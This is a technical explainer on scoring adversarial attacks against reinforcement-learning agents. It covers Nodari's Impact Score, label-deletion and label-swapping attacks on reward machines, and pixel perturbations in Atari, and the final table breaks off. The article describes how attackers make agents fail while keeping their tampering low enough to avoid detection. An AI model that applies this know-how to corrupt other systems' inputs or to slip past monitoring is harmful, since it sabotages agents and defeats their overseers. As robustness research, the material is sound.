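# Impact scores for adversarial attacks on agents: combining tampering rate and failure rate

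## What does an attack on a trained agent do, and what can be counted?

An impact score is a single number for how much damage an adversarial attack does to a trained agent, taking into account how much the attacker interfered. The agent is a program that has learned a task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward as feedback. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the agent perform badly, often by corrupting the information it receives while it works. Researchers who test these attacks report several figures, including the share of the information the attacker altered, the share of attempts the agent then failed, and the reward it lost. An attack can look strong on one figure and weak on another, so some researchers have tried to combine them.

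### The Cookie World task

Nearly all the vocabulary comes from a toy problem called Cookie World, which Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Reward Machines*. It is a small grid with three rooms joined by a hallway. One room contains a button. Pressing it makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two rooms, and pressing it again removes that cookie and produces a new one, again at random. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cookie and nothing for anything else.

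At each time step the agent receives an observation, which here covers only the room it currently occupies, and takes an action, which is a move in one of four directions. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and training is a search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the total reward from one episode is the return. (Training algorithms usually count later rewards for less, but the plain total is enough for scoring a test.)

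Nodari's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Brescia, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, used a version in which the episode ends when the agent eats the cookie. The agent gets a return of 1 if it does this within 500 steps; otherwise it fails and gets 0. One action in ten has a random outcome, which stops the agent from just memorising a route.

Nodari trained ten agents for 300,000 steps each, then ran each one through 1,000 episodes without any attack. The agents succeeded in every episode, taking 35.8 steps on average. If they had sometimes failed on their own, it would be hard to tell which failures an attack caused.

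### Labels and reward machines

Standing in the hallway, the agent observes the same thing before and after it has pressed the button, although the right move is different. It needs some form of memory. In Nodari's experiments a reward machine provides it: a small automaton, meaning a handful of states with rules for moving from one to the next, that tracks progress through the task. (The name reflects its other use, since during training it also determines the reward.)

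The Cookie World machine has five states. In the first, the agent still has to press the button. In the second, a cookie exists but its room is unknown. The third and fourth each mean that the cookie is in a particular room, and the fifth marks the end of the episode.

The machine changes state based on labels. At every step, a separate piece of software, the labelling function, converts what the agent observes and does into a short list of events. These labels record which room the agent is in, whether the button or the cookie is in view, and whether the agent has just pressed the button or eaten the cookie. A missing label can also change the state. For example, if the agent enters one of the two candidate rooms and the labels include no cookie, the machine moves to the state for the other room.

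Nodari's agents learn, in effect, a separate policy for each state of the machine, so a machine in the wrong state means the wrong policy. There are two basic ways to get there:

- **A missing label.** The agent presses the button but the "button pressed" label never arrives. The machine stays in its first state, and the agent goes on behaving as if there were no cookie to look for.
- **A false label.** A "button pressed" label arrives although nobody has pressed anything. The machine moves on, and the agent goes looking for a cookie that does not exist. In the simplified two-room version that Nodari uses as an illustration, it heads left forever.

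An attacker can cause either kind of error on purpose, but both can also occur without one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that detects coffee machines on a grid of 108 squares, two of which contain one. The sensor is right 99% of the time, both when a coffee machine is present and when it is absent. Yet when it fires, the chance that a coffee machine is present is only about 65%, because the 106 empty squares produce so many of the alarms. Citing Nodari's thesis, the paper adds that wrong labels make agents skip necessary subtasks or pursue the wrong objective.

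### Interference at test time

The attacks considered here happen after training. The agent under attack, usually called the victim, has a fixed policy. The attacker changes some of the victim's observations and nothing else.

Attackers can induce either faulty learning or faulty decisions, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024). Attacks during training target the learning. In reward poisoning, for example, an adversary modifies the reward signals so that the agent learns a policy of the adversary's choosing (*When Can You Poison Rewards?*, 2026). A test-time attack feeds the agent bad information without changing its policy.

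In Nodari's set-up, the attacker sits between the labelling function and the victim, and deletes or replaces labels. Nodari chose this set-up because organisations tend to train agents in isolated environments behind layers of defences, whereas a deployed agent is more exposed, and its labelling function may well run as a separate program or even on a separate server. The attacker aims only to stop the victim from doing its task, not to steer it towards any particular behaviour.

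*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar restriction on attacks against world-model agents, which choose actions using a learned model of how their environment behaves. The victims play Atari video games and carry out simulated control tasks. The attacker may change each pixel value of an image by no more than a small fixed amount, and cannot change the environment, the reward function or the victim's parameters. Labels count as part of the observation, so deleting a label and changing pixels both alter what the agent observes.

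### Tampering, failure and lost reward

Three quantities come out of such a test fairly directly. The tampering rate is the share of an episode's observations that the attacker altered, averaged over episodes. The failure rate is the share of episodes in which the victim does not complete its task. The reward drop is the return without the attack minus the return under it, usually divided by some scale so that tasks with different scoring become comparable. (Papers differ on the details of all three.)

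In Cookie World the failure rate and the reward drop are equal, because every failure loses exactly one point. They can differ when a task has more than one way to fail. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) also tested agents on Symbol World, where the agent has to collect the symbol named in an instruction. The right symbol earns 1, a wrong one −1, and running out of time 0. With random noise in half of the labelling function's outputs, the agents failed in about 7% of episodes, always by collecting a wrong symbol. Each failure loses two points relative to a success, so the average return fell by about 0.14. Timeouts in 14% of episodes would have produced the same drop. The reward drop alone therefore cannot distinguish rare failures that lose more points from common ones that lose fewer.

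The failure rate is hard to define for many Atari games, because an episode ends with a score and no obvious threshold separates passing from failing. For those games, the drop in reward has to serve as the main measure of an attack's effect.

Some of Nodari's results for Cookie World show how loosely tampering and failure are connected:

| What happens to the labels | Tampering rate | Failure rate |
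|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Delete "button pressed" the first time only | 2.68% | 0% |
| Delete labels at random | about 50% | 11.71% |
| Delete or swap labels at random | about 50% | 54.82% |
| Delete "button pressed" every time | 73.44% | 100% |

The attack in the second row looks stealthy but achieves nothing. It alters 2.68% of observations, or roughly one in an episode of about 36 steps. According to Nodari, the victim presses the button, gets no label, moves away, and presses again. This time the label arrives and the episode continues as usual. Ranking attacks only by how little they alter would put this one near the top.

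Ranking by failures alone has the opposite defect. The attack in the last row blocks every "button pressed" label and every episode fails, but the attacker alters nearly three quarters of the labelling function's outputs. On a harder task called Keys World, one of Nodari's attacks reached a 100% failure rate by altering 100% of the outputs. Any defender who monitors the labels at all ought to notice that. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) point out in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a defender who easily detects an attack will stop it. The attack may then never reach the failure rate measured in a laboratory, where nobody is trying to stop it. This assumes that more tampering is easier to spot, which is plausible but far from certain.

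The two middle rows have the same tampering rate, but one has nearly five times as many failures as the other. In Cookie World, false labels do far more harm than missing ones, and the tampering rate does not reflect this difference.

None of the three figures measures how much an attack delays success. With half the labels subject to random deletion or swapping, the Cookie World victims that still succeeded took 45 steps on average instead of 36. They earned the same reward of 1, so an undiscounted return does not reflect the delay.

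### Who wants a single number

The safest course would therefore be to report the raw figures side by side without combining them. People who want a single number have at least three different uses for it, with somewhat different requirements.

Ranking attacks is the simplest of them. Nodari ran two families of targeted attack, each in two variants and with five timing rules, against six groups of victims. That makes 120 pairs of tampering and failure rates (some of them identical), not counting the runs with random noise. Some comparisons are easy because one attack causes more failures with less tampering. In others, such as the second and last rows of the table, each attack is better on one count. To rank those, someone has to decide how much tampering a failure is worth, and Nodari's Impact Score is one way to make that decision.

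Other researchers need a score because they use an automatic search to choose the attack. Guo and colleagues search over the type of attack, the size of the pixel changes, the number of optimisation steps and several other settings. Trying every combination would take too much computation, because each one has to run against the victim, possibly for several full episodes. Tuning by hand tends to produce weak attacks, and a victim tested only against weak attacks looks more robust than it is. The search maximises a weighted combination of lost reward and disturbed actions, with deductions for computing time and erratic results. Computing time matters to whoever runs the search but doesn't measure harm to the victim, so a score designed to guide a search is not necessarily a good measure of harm.

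In 2022, Li and colleagues argued that the field lacked suitable indicators and that reinforcement learning had no clear definition of a successful attack. Their attacker is itself a learning agent that decides at each step whether to interfere. They train it on a reward that combines effectiveness with restraint, and propose the components of that reward as measures for evaluating attacks. An attacker trained to maximise a score ought to do well on it, so a high value is weaker evidence in its favour than it would be for an attack designed without that score in mind.

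The remaining use is comparing how well different victims hold up against the same attack. Nodari trained a second group of Cookie World agents with reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress during training. When the attacker deleted every "button pressed" label, both groups failed in every episode, but the tampering rate was 73% for the ordinary agents and 93% for the shaped ones. Nodari interprets the higher rate as a gain in robustness, since the attacker had to do more work for the same result.

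That reading is open to doubt. In both cases the attacker deleted the label whenever it appeared, and every episode ran to the 500-step limit. The extra tampering must therefore come from the victims triggering the label on more steps, presumably because the shaped agents stayed at the button more persistently once stuck. If so, the tampering rate here partly measures how the victim fails, and any score that includes it will make the shaped agents look more resistant even if they are not.

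## What exactly do papers count as tampering, failure and lost reward?

Nodari's definitions of the two rates are short. Suppose that an agent runs *n* episodes, that episode *i* lasts *Tᵢ* steps, and that the attacker alters *kᵢ* of the labelling function's outputs during it. Then:

- failure rate = number of failed episodes / *n*
- tampering rate = (*k₁*/*T₁* + *k₂*/*T₂* + … + *kₙ*/*Tₙ*) / *n*

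Nodari calculates both for each agent over 1,000 episodes and then takes the average over all the agents of a given type.

Both formulas depend on choices that the final percentages don't show. For failure, the main choice is the time limit. Cookie World agents get 500 steps for a task that normally takes about 36, so an attack can slow them down a lot without causing a failure. With a limit of 50 steps, some of the delays under random noise would presumably have counted as failures.

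Averaging over agents can also mislead. One of Nodari's attacks on Cookie World hides the label that identifies the agent's room when the room is otherwise empty. When the attacker did this at every opportunity, the failure rate was exactly 80.00%. There were ten agents, so the round number suggests that eight of them failed in every episode and the other two never did. Nodari describes such rates as the chance that an agent fails, but if this guess is right, no individual agent had an 80% chance of failing.

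### Which steps and episodes go in the denominator

The tampering rate raises a harder problem because there are two natural ways to average it across episodes. If an attacker alters ten observations in a 20-step episode and ten in a 500-step episode, the separate rates are 50% and 2%, and their mean is 26%. Pooling the steps gives 20 altered observations out of 520, or 3.8%.

Nodari uses the mean, which weights every episode equally, however short. The pooled figure weights every step equally, so it matches the share in a log of all the observations. Both are reasonable, but they differ here by a factor of nearly seven, and if a paper mentions only "the share of observations attacked", the phrase could refer to either.

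Attacks change how long episodes last, which changes the tampering rate even when the number of alterations stays the same. In Cookie World, one altered label makes up about 2.8% of a normal 36-step episode. If the same alteration leaves the victim stuck until the 500-step time limit, it makes up 0.2% of the episode, so the tampering rate is about fourteen times lower when the attack works.

Something like this may have affected Nodari's results for Keys World, where the agent has to fetch keys and open two doors. One attack blocks a chosen change of state in the victim's reward machine, but only the first time it comes up. Against the ordinary agent, the tampering rate was 0.19% and the failure rate 66%. Against agents trained with reward shaping, the tampering rate was 0.82% and the failure rate 4%. It is tempting to conclude that the attacker altered far fewer labels in the first case.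 However, one altered label is 1.5% of a normal 65-step episode in Keys World and 0.2% of a failed one, so the lower rate could come from the failures themselves. (The figures for ordinary training also rest on a single agent, because the other nine had learned poor policies.)

In other environments the bias is in the opposite direction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked an agent that drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS, with episodes of about 400 steps. One altered step is 0.25% of a full episode, but 1.5% of the steps the victim observed if it causes a crash that ends the episode at step 67. A successful attack therefore looks more sparing where failure means getting stuck than where it means a crash.

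The number of alterations behind a tampering rate also depends on the length of the episode. When Nodari's attacker deleted every "button pressed" label in Cookie World, the tampering rate was 73%, or about 367 deletions in each 500-step episode. When labels were randomly deleted half of the time, the victims that still succeeded took 43 steps on average, which means about 22 deletions. The first rate is about one and a half times the second, but the number of deletions is roughly seventeen times as large.

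A tampering rate may also include episodes in which the attacker did nothing. Under some of Nodari's timing rules, the attacker strikes only with a set probability when an opportunity arises. For the "button pressed" label in Cookie World, probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50% gave tampering rates of 0.84%, 1.12% and 1.39%. These are almost exactly 30%, 40% and 50% of 2.8%, the rate for one altered label in a normal episode. So the 0.84% rate most likely comes from a set of episodes in which 70% had no tampering.

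None of those attacks caused a failure, but the same issue affects failure rates. If an attacker targets 30% of episodes and all of those fail, the failure rate is 30% over all episodes and 100% over the attacked ones. The 30% figure is better for estimating total damage, and the 100% figure is better for judging how reliable the attack is.

### What the tampering rate leaves out

The numerator has problems as well. An altered observation counts as one, whether the attacker changed it slightly or replaced it completely.

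This makes the tampering rate almost useless for the attacks in Guo and colleagues' search. The attacker perturbs the image at each decision point tested, so the rate would be close to 100% nearly everywhere. The attacks differ in the size of the perturbation, which the rate doesn't measure. For the strongest attack the search found on each Atari game, the limit on the change to a pixel ranges from 8 to 26 on a 255-point scale.

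The number of features altered is missing too. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) examines how little of an image an attacker needs to change. In its most extreme setting, the attacker alters one pixel, or about 0.01% of the input. The attacker can only submit images and see how probable each action becomes. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, searches for the pixel position and value that maximise the probability of the best alternative action minus the probability of the action the agent originally preferred. If this difference is positive, an agent that always takes its most probable action will switch.

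Qu and colleagues tested four policies on the game Breakout, each trained with a different algorithm, and found that single-pixel changes significantly reduced the performance of all four. They also report that attacking about 1% of frames was enough to fool one of the policies. The tampering rate measures the share of frames attacked, not how much each frame is changed. An attacker who changes one pixel in every frame therefore has a tampering rate of 100%, while one who replaces the whole image in 1% of frames has a rate of 1%, despite changing about a hundred times as many pixels in total.

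Finally, the tampering rate includes alterations that have no effect. Nodari designed one family of attacks to avoid these. The attacker knows the current state of the victim's reward machine and deletes a label only when this would block a targeted change of state. In Keys World, this attacker made every episode fail with a tampering rate of 64%. A simpler attacker, who deleted the target label wherever it appeared, got the same failure rate by altering 100% of the outputs. Presumably many of the simpler attacker's deletions had no effect on the machine, but the two attackers also had different targets, which may explain part of the gap.

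The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) describes an "adversarial budget" with two parts: the maximum number of features the attacker may change in an observation, and the probability of changing each observation. This distinguishes an attacker who changes one pixel from one who replaces whole images. The budget is an upper limit, so the actual tampering may be lower.

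### Steps to success, time to failure and targets

Sun and colleagues measure tampering by the number of steps an attacker has to alter to break an agent, rather than by a percentage. They cap the number of attacked steps, starting at one and raising it, and look for the lowest cap at which the average return falls sharply. In TORCS, one step was enough, while a 2017 method by Lin and colleagues needed about 80 steps out of 400 for the same effect. In the Atari games Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues' best attack needed two steps, while the earlier method needed six in Pong and five in Breakout.

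This count has an advantage over a rate because it doesn't shrink when the victim gets stuck. Similar counts can also correspond to very different rates, since the six steps in Pong are 9.0% of the steps and the five in Breakout are 4.5%. Sun and colleagues don't define "sharply" with a fixed threshold for success, so someone else could read a different number of steps off the same curve. For one of their methods, they also give the Atari count per life, and a game can include several lives.

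"Time to failure" is a particularly confusing name because it has two meanings. Kiourti and colleagues, as described by Ilahi and colleagues, use it for the number of consecutive observations an attacker has to alter before the agent fails completely. In Nodari's thesis, it is the number of steps an episode lasts before the agent fails, whether or not the attacker altered them. When half of the labelling function's outputs had random false labels, the Symbol World agents that failed did so after 22.6 steps on average. That figure measures the length of a failed episode, so we can learn little from it about how much interference the failure required.

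Kiourti and colleagues also report the share of targeted actions, or how often the victim takes the particular action the attacker wants. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RAT* that lost reward is too generic when the attacker wants more than a bad result. In their example, minimising a coin-collecting robot's reward keeps it away from the coins, but an attacker may want it to run into a bomb. If the reward only counts coins, a robot that wanders off and one that hits the bomb could have the same return. The natural measure of success for such attacks is how often the victim does what the attacker intended, and the ordinary failure rate may be a poor substitute.

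Another option is to measure distance. Sun and colleagues decide when to attack by predicting where the victim will be a few steps later, with and without interference. In TORCS, they compare the car's distance from the centre of the road in the two predictions and attack if the difference exceeds a threshold. This measure captures near misses, which a failure rate ignores, but it needs a sensible definition of danger for each task. It is also a forecast, which Sun and colleagues found identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

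### Changed actions and lost reward

Alterations can do harm only by changing what the victim does, so counting the changed actions seems natural. Guo and colleagues report an action flip rate, the share of decision points at which the altered observation changes the victim's preferred action. In tasks with continuous actions, such as forces on a joint, they count a flip whenever the total change exceeds a small threshold.

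They report the reward drop separately, dividing the lost return by the absolute value of the clean return plus 1. These are some of the results for the strongest attack found on each task:

| Task | Action flip rate | Reward drop |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari) | 52% | 0.000 |
| Seaquest (Atari) | 65% | 0.275 |
| Pong (Atari) | 32% | 1.971 |
| Walker stand (simulated control) | 92% | 0.149 |
| Acrobot swing-up (simulated control) | 33% | 0.986 |

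Freeway seems to be the clearest case of tampering without lost reward, since more than half of the actions changed and the victim's reward didn't drop. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the drop was zero for every attack Guo and colleagues tried, including those from the methods they compared against. The victim may never have scored even without an attack, and so had no reward to lose.

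The other rows don't have this problem. The attack on Seaquest changed twice the share of actions that the attack on Pong did, but caused about a seventh of the reward drop. (The reward drop for Pong can exceed 1 because Pong scores can fall below zero.) The two control tasks differ even more. Sometimes a changed action helps the victim. In the game Private Eye, the best configuration of one type of attack had a reward drop of −3.286, so the victim scored much more with the attack than without it.

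When a flip causes little or no loss, the likely reasons are that the two actions lead to almost the same result or that the victim corrects the mistake on the next step. For continuous actions, the threshold is another likely reason, because a change just above it counts as much as a complete reversal. This may be why so many of the control tasks have flip rates above 90%.

Conversely, a single changed action can ruin an episode. Sun and colleagues describe one run in TORCS in which their method considered every possible steering angle at each step. At step 36, none of them would have put the car in much danger, so the attacker did nothing. At step 64, one wrong turn of the wheel could take the car dangerously far from the centre of the road by step 67. The policy may choose well after that, but from a position that good driving would never have led to. One changed action in a 400-step episode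 is a flip rate of 0.25%.

The timing of the attacks explains much of this. Lin and colleagues' method attacks when the agent strongly prefers one action over the others. According to Sun and colleagues, in TORCS this tends to happen on straight stretches, where the car earns the most reward but can recover from an error. Sun and colleagues' method tends to attack near corners, where the car is less stable. The flip rate gives a wrong turn the same weight in either place.

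With reward machines, one alteration can have a lasting effect even if the attacker never interferes again. In Symbol World, a false label at the moment the agent reads its instruction can put the machine in the state for the wrong symbol. The agent then pursues that symbol competently. Nodari notes that later noise makes no difference. If the comparison at each step removes only the current alteration, the attack may have changed one action or even none, since the later labels are genuine. If the comparison is with an agent that never received the false label, most of the remaining actions may count as changed. A flip rate for agents with memory therefore has to specify whether the comparison keeps earlier alterations in the agent's history.

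### No standard set of counts

Researchers have long complained about this variety. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, called the field's metrics "generally ad hoc and non-generalizable". Their examples included the smallest perturbation that makes an attack succeed, the number of steps or episodes needed to reach the attacker's objective, and the mean return. They added that inconsistent metrics made results hard to compare, even between studies of the same problem. In 2020, Ilahi and colleagues reviewed newer proposals, including the adversarial budget and Kiourti and colleagues' three metrics, and judged them insufficient for the range of attacks and defences in use.

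Later papers have added measures without settling on a common set:

| Paper | Year | How it measures interference | How it measures harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 2019 | Pixels altered per frame; share of frames attacked | Lower reward |
| Sun and colleagues | 2020 | Number of steps attacked | Lower average return; crashes in TORCS |
| Nodari | 2023 | Share of labelling outputs altered, averaged over episodes | Share of episodes failed; steps to success or failure |
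| Bai and colleagues | 2024 | Limit on the size of each perturbation | Whether the victim adopts the behaviour the attacker wants |
| Guo and colleagues | 2026 | Limit on the change to each pixel | Reward drop; action flip rate |

Readers can rarely convert one row into another because they usually cannot recover the necessary quantities from the published averages. To calculate a tampering rate from Sun and colleagues' step counts, they would also need the length of every attacked episode. Guo and colleagues' reward drops would give a failure rate only with a pass mark for each game and the score from each episode, because an average return doesn't show how many episodes fell below the mark. Researchers could record all of these quantities during a run with little extra work.

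## How does the Impact Score work, and what did it show?

Nodari's Impact Score uses two of these quantities, the failure rate and the tampering rate:

Impact Score = α × √(failure rate) / (tampering rate + α)

Both rates are fractions between 0 and 1, and the constant α is 0.5 for every attack and group of agents in the thesis. A higher score means a stronger attack.

For example, random noise in 1% of the labelling function's outputs made the Cookie World agents fail in 1.72% of episodes. The square root of 0.0172 is 0.1311. Multiplying this by 0.5 and dividing by 0.51 (the tampering rate of 0.01 plus α) gives 0.1286, which is the score in Nodari's results.

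The score is 0 when no episode fails and would reach 1 only if every episode failed without any tampering. Otherwise, it rises with the failure rate and falls with the tampering rate. An attack that causes more failures and involves less tampering than another therefore scores higher for any value of α. The details of the formula affect the ranking of two attacks only when one has the higher failure rate and the other has the lower tampering rate.

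### Two assumptions and a calibration

Nodari built the score on two assumptions. First, an attack is more effective when the failure rate is higher and detection is less likely. Second, additional failures benefit the attacker less when the attack is easy to detect, so a reliable but conspicuous attack "might be as good as a stealthier, less reliable one".

An increase in failures raises the score less when there is more tampering, because the formula multiplies a term for failures by a term for tampering. Going from 25% to 100% failures raises the score by 0.5 with no tampering, but by only 0.17 if the attacker alters every label.

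The experiments didn't include a detector, so the tampering rate stands in for the likelihood of detection. Nodari assumes that a 20% tampering rate means a 50% chance of detection, and calls this assumption arbitrary. Under this assumption, an attack with no tampering and 50% failures is as good as one with 20% tampering and 100% failures, since each has a 50% chance of succeeding.

With α at 0.5, these two attacks score 0.707 and 0.714. They would tie exactly at an α of about 0.483, so Nodari presumably rounded it to 0.5.

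### The score as a chance of undetected failure

The calibration is easier to understand from the square of the score:

Impact Score² = failure rate × (α / (tampering rate + α))²

The failure rate is the chance that an episode fails. The other factor is 1 when there is no tampering and shrinks as tampering increases. At 20% tampering it is 0.51, close to the 50% chance of escaping detection that Nodari assumed. The squared score can therefore naturally be read as the chance that an attack causes a failure and nobody notices.

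Nodari doesn't state this reading explicitly, but the calibration works only with the squaring. If the unsquared factor were the chance of escaping detection, 20% tampering would imply a 29% chance of detection instead of 50%.

The same formula then implies a chance of detection for every other tampering rate, and a ceiling on the score:

| Tampering rate | Implied chance of detection | Highest possible score |
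|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.83 |
| 20% | 49% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 89% | 0.33 |

Only the 20% row comes from an assumption Nodari stated. The other rows follow from the shape of the curve. The last one is hard to believe because it implies that an attacker who alters every label in every episode goes unnoticed one time in nine.

Multiplying the two chances is also valid only if failure and detection are independent. This is doubtful for attacks that leave the victim stuck until the time limit, because the failed episodes then contain the most altered labels, so a defender would be more likely to detect the attack in episodes where it succeeds.

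### What α does

Nodari says α is there to keep the score between 0 and 1, but any positive α would do that, because α / (tampering rate + α) never exceeds 1. Even a formula with no adjustable constant, such as √(failure rate) / (1 + tampering rate), would stay in that range.

The choice of α determines how much tampering lowers an attack's score. At α = 0.1, a 20% tampering rate implies an 89% chance of detection, while at α = 2 it implies 17%. Changing α can therefore change which attack scores highest.

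An attack that tampers more must cause more failures to earn the same Impact Score. Two attacks tie when the ratio of their failure rates equals the square of the ratio of their (tampering rate + α) values. At α = 0.5, an attack that alters 10% of labels needs 1.44 times as many failures as one that alters almost none. An attack that alters 50% needs four times as many, and one that alters 100% needs nine times as many.

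This is why an attack with a 100% tampering rate and a 100% failure rate scores only 0.33. A practically invisible attack that made 11% of episodes fail would get the same score. That may be reasonable if a defender is watching the labels and can shut the attack down, but if nobody is watching, the attack that makes every episode fail causes about nine times as many failures.

The score also falls fastest at low tampering rates. Going from 0% to 10% tampering lowers it by 17%, but going from 90% to 100% lowers it by only 7%. An attacker who already alters most of the labels therefore loses little of the score by altering the rest.

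### The square root

At a fixed tampering rate, the Impact Score grows with the square root of the failure rate, so an attack has to cause four times as many failures to double its score. Nodari describes an attack's effectiveness as "directly proportional" to the failure rate, which is true of the squared score but not of the score itself.

The square root magnifies differences at the low end of the scale. With no tampering, going from 0% to 1% failures raises the score as much as going from 81% to 100%. So a score of 0.1 can look like a modest success when it may correspond to one failed episode in a hundred.

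Squaring all the scores would keep the attacks in the same order and make the differences between them easier to interpret. Removing the root but keeping the rest of the formula would give failures more weight relative to tampering, which would change the order of some attacks.

### How Nodari tested the attacks

Cookie World, Keys World and Symbol World all use the same map. Keys World has two keys, and the agent can carry only one at a time. Symbol World has nine possible instructions, each naming a symbol and where to collect it. Nodari first considered a published set of memory tasks, but the information agents must remember in them is awkward to express in a reward machine. He acknowledges that the three grid worlds are simple and fairly similar.

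Nodari followed the same procedure in each world, with ten ordinary agents and ten shaped ones. Without an attack, the tested agents always succeeded, and the Symbol World agents were fastest, averaging 18.6 steps.

Most of the nine ordinary Keys World agents with poor policies had learned to walk into a wall at certain spots in the hallway and wait for a random move to free them. This worked during training because random moves came both from the environment and from the agent's own exploration. In testing there was no exploration, and the ten ordinary agents succeeded in only about 30% of episodes on average. Nodari therefore kept only the one that had learned a good policy.

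The attacks fall into three families:

- In a random noise attack, each output of the labelling function has a fixed chance, from 1% to 50%, of losing labels ("blinding noise") or of having a label swapped or removed ("hallucination noise").
- In an event-blinding attack, the attacker deletes a chosen label when it appears, without knowing the state of the victim's reward machine.
- In an edge-blinding attack, the attacker knows that state and deletes labels only when they would trigger a chosen change of state.

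To choose a target for either kind of targeted blinding, the attacker first watches the victim without interfering. Under Nodari's procedure, the attacker favors targets that appear in the most episodes, then those that appear earliest, then the rarest. Nodari calls these rules of thumb and does not claim that they find the best target.

One of the five timing rules hides every occurrence of the target, and another hides only the first unbroken run of occurrences. The other three also hide a single run, but start with a trigger probability of 30%, 40% or 50%.

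### Random noise

As Nodari and Cerutti describe it, hallucination noise picks one label from the output and replaces it with one drawn at random from all the labels in that world. If the draw gives the same label again, the procedure deletes it. Cookie World has eight labels, so about seven draws in eight give a different one.

These are the results for the ordinary Cookie World agents:

| Noise level | Failure rate | Impact Score |
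|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.72% | 0.1286 |
| 5% | 7.98% | 0.2568 |
| 10% | 15.76% | 0.3308 |
| 20% | 28.14% | 0.3789 |
| 30% | 38.65% | 0.3886 |
| 40% | 46.87% | 0.3803 |
| 50% | 54.82% | 0.3702 |

The tampering rate here is the noise level. Failures keep rising up to 50% noise, but the score peaks at 30%. Nodari attributes the peak to diminishing returns from additional noise.

Going from 30% to 40% noise raises (tampering rate + α) from 0.8 to 0.9. Failures then have to grow by a factor of (0.9 / 0.8)², or 1.27, to keep the score level. They grew by a factor of only 1.21, so the score fell.

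Even if failures rose in exact proportion to tampering, the score would peak where the tampering rate equals α, here 50%, and then fall. The noise level with the highest score therefore depends partly on the agents and partly on α, which Nodari chose arbitrarily.

The two groups in Keys World behaved almost identically, but their Impact Scores peaked at different noise levels. With 50% hallucination noise, the ordinary agent failed in 80.90% of episodes and the shaped agents in 79.16%. The ordinary agent's score was highest at that level (0.4497), while the shaped agents' score was highest at 40% noise (0.4467) and only slightly lower at 50% (0.4449). Choosing the most damaging noise level by score alone would therefore give a different answer for each group.

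Blinding noise, which only deletes labels, was much weaker than hallucination noise in Cookie World, where their highest scores were 0.1711 and 0.3886. In Keys World, blinding noise reached 0.3844 against the ordinary agent. In Symbol World, the ordinary agents never failed under blinding noise, so the score was 0 at every level even though the agents took up to 20% longer to succeed.

### Event-blinding attacks

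In all three worlds, the attacker's procedure selected the label for an otherwise empty room. Nodari tested two variants of event-blinding, one that deletes the target from any output containing it and one that deletes an output only if the whole of it matches the target. The results were identical, because the target was a single label. These are the results of both variants on the ordinary Cookie World agents:

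| Timing rule | Tampering rate | Failure rate | Impact Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every occurrence | 88.87% | 80.00% | 0.3220 |
| First run only | 73.58% | 70.00% | 0.3385 |
| Triggered run, 30% | 75.26% | 56.93% | 0.3012 |
| Triggered run, 40% | 75.55% | 61.80% | 0.3131 |
| Triggered run, 50% | 74.91% | 65.40% | 0.3237 |

Hiding the first run produced more failures with less tampering than any of the three triggered rules, so any sensible score would rank it above them.

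The comparison with hiding every occurrence is less clear. That rule caused the most failures but ranks third by score, narrowly behind the 50% triggered rule. The squared scores are 10.4% for hiding every occurrence, 10.5% for the 50% triggered rule and 11.5% for hiding the first run, so by this measure the attacks are nearly equivalent. If the formula used the failure rate without the square root, hiding every occurrence would rank first, at 0.288 against 0.283 for hiding the first run.

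Hiding only the first run still altered 73.58% of labels because the run lasts as long as the victim keeps producing the same label, and a victim that never leaves the hallway produces it for all 500 steps. The figures are consistent with seven of the ten agents always getting stuck there and the other three always getting out. The seven would contribute 70 percentage points to the average tampering rate. The other three would contribute the remaining 3.58 points if about 12% of the labels in each of their episodes were altered, or four steps out of 36, which is a plausible time for walking out of the hallway.

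Failure and detection would also not be independent in this case. On the score's detection curve, an attack that alters every label goes undetected one time in nine. If seven of ten agents always failed under those conditions and the other three never did, the chance of an undetected failure would be 0.7 / 9, or 7.8%. The squared score is 11.5%, about 1.5 times as high.

More generally, when an attack only traps some of its victims, the tampering rate roughly equals the failure rate. Writing *f* for both, the score becomes 0.5√*f* / (*f* + 0.5). It peaks at 0.354, when *f* = 0.5. An attack that traps every victim scores 0.333, the same as one that traps a quarter of them.

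The results from Keys World fit this pattern. When the attacker hid every occurrence or the first run, the ordinary agent never left the hallway. It failed every time with 100% tampering, which gave a score of 0.33. The 30% triggered rule scored higher, at 0.3632, because it caused almost as many failures (99.10%) with 87.04% tampering. In Symbol World, hiding the first run scored 0.3031, with a 39.52% failure rate and 53.69% tampering. Hiding every occurrence caused more failures (70.11%) but scored lower, at 0.2812, because it altered nearly all the labels.

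Shaped agents resisted event-blinding much better than ordinary agents. In Cookie World, hiding every occurrence made them fail in 20.50% of episodes, compared with 80.00% for ordinary agents, and the score fell from 0.3220 to 0.2089. The score fell proportionally less than the failure rate, partly because of the square root and partly because the attacker also altered fewer labels, 58.36% instead of 88.87%.

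### Edge-blinding attacks

In Cookie World, the edge-blinding attacks deleted the "button pressed" label. Deleting it every time scored 0.4051 against the ordinary agents. This attack had almost the same tampering rate as the event-blinding attack that hid the first run, but it caused more failures. The other four timing rules never caused a failure, so they scored 0.

The most striking results in the thesis come from the single ordinary agent in Keys World. Nodari attacked it both by blocking one chosen change of state and by blocking every change leading into a chosen state, a variant called state-blinding:

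| Attack and timing rule | Tampering rate | Failure rate | Impact Score |
|---|---|---|---|
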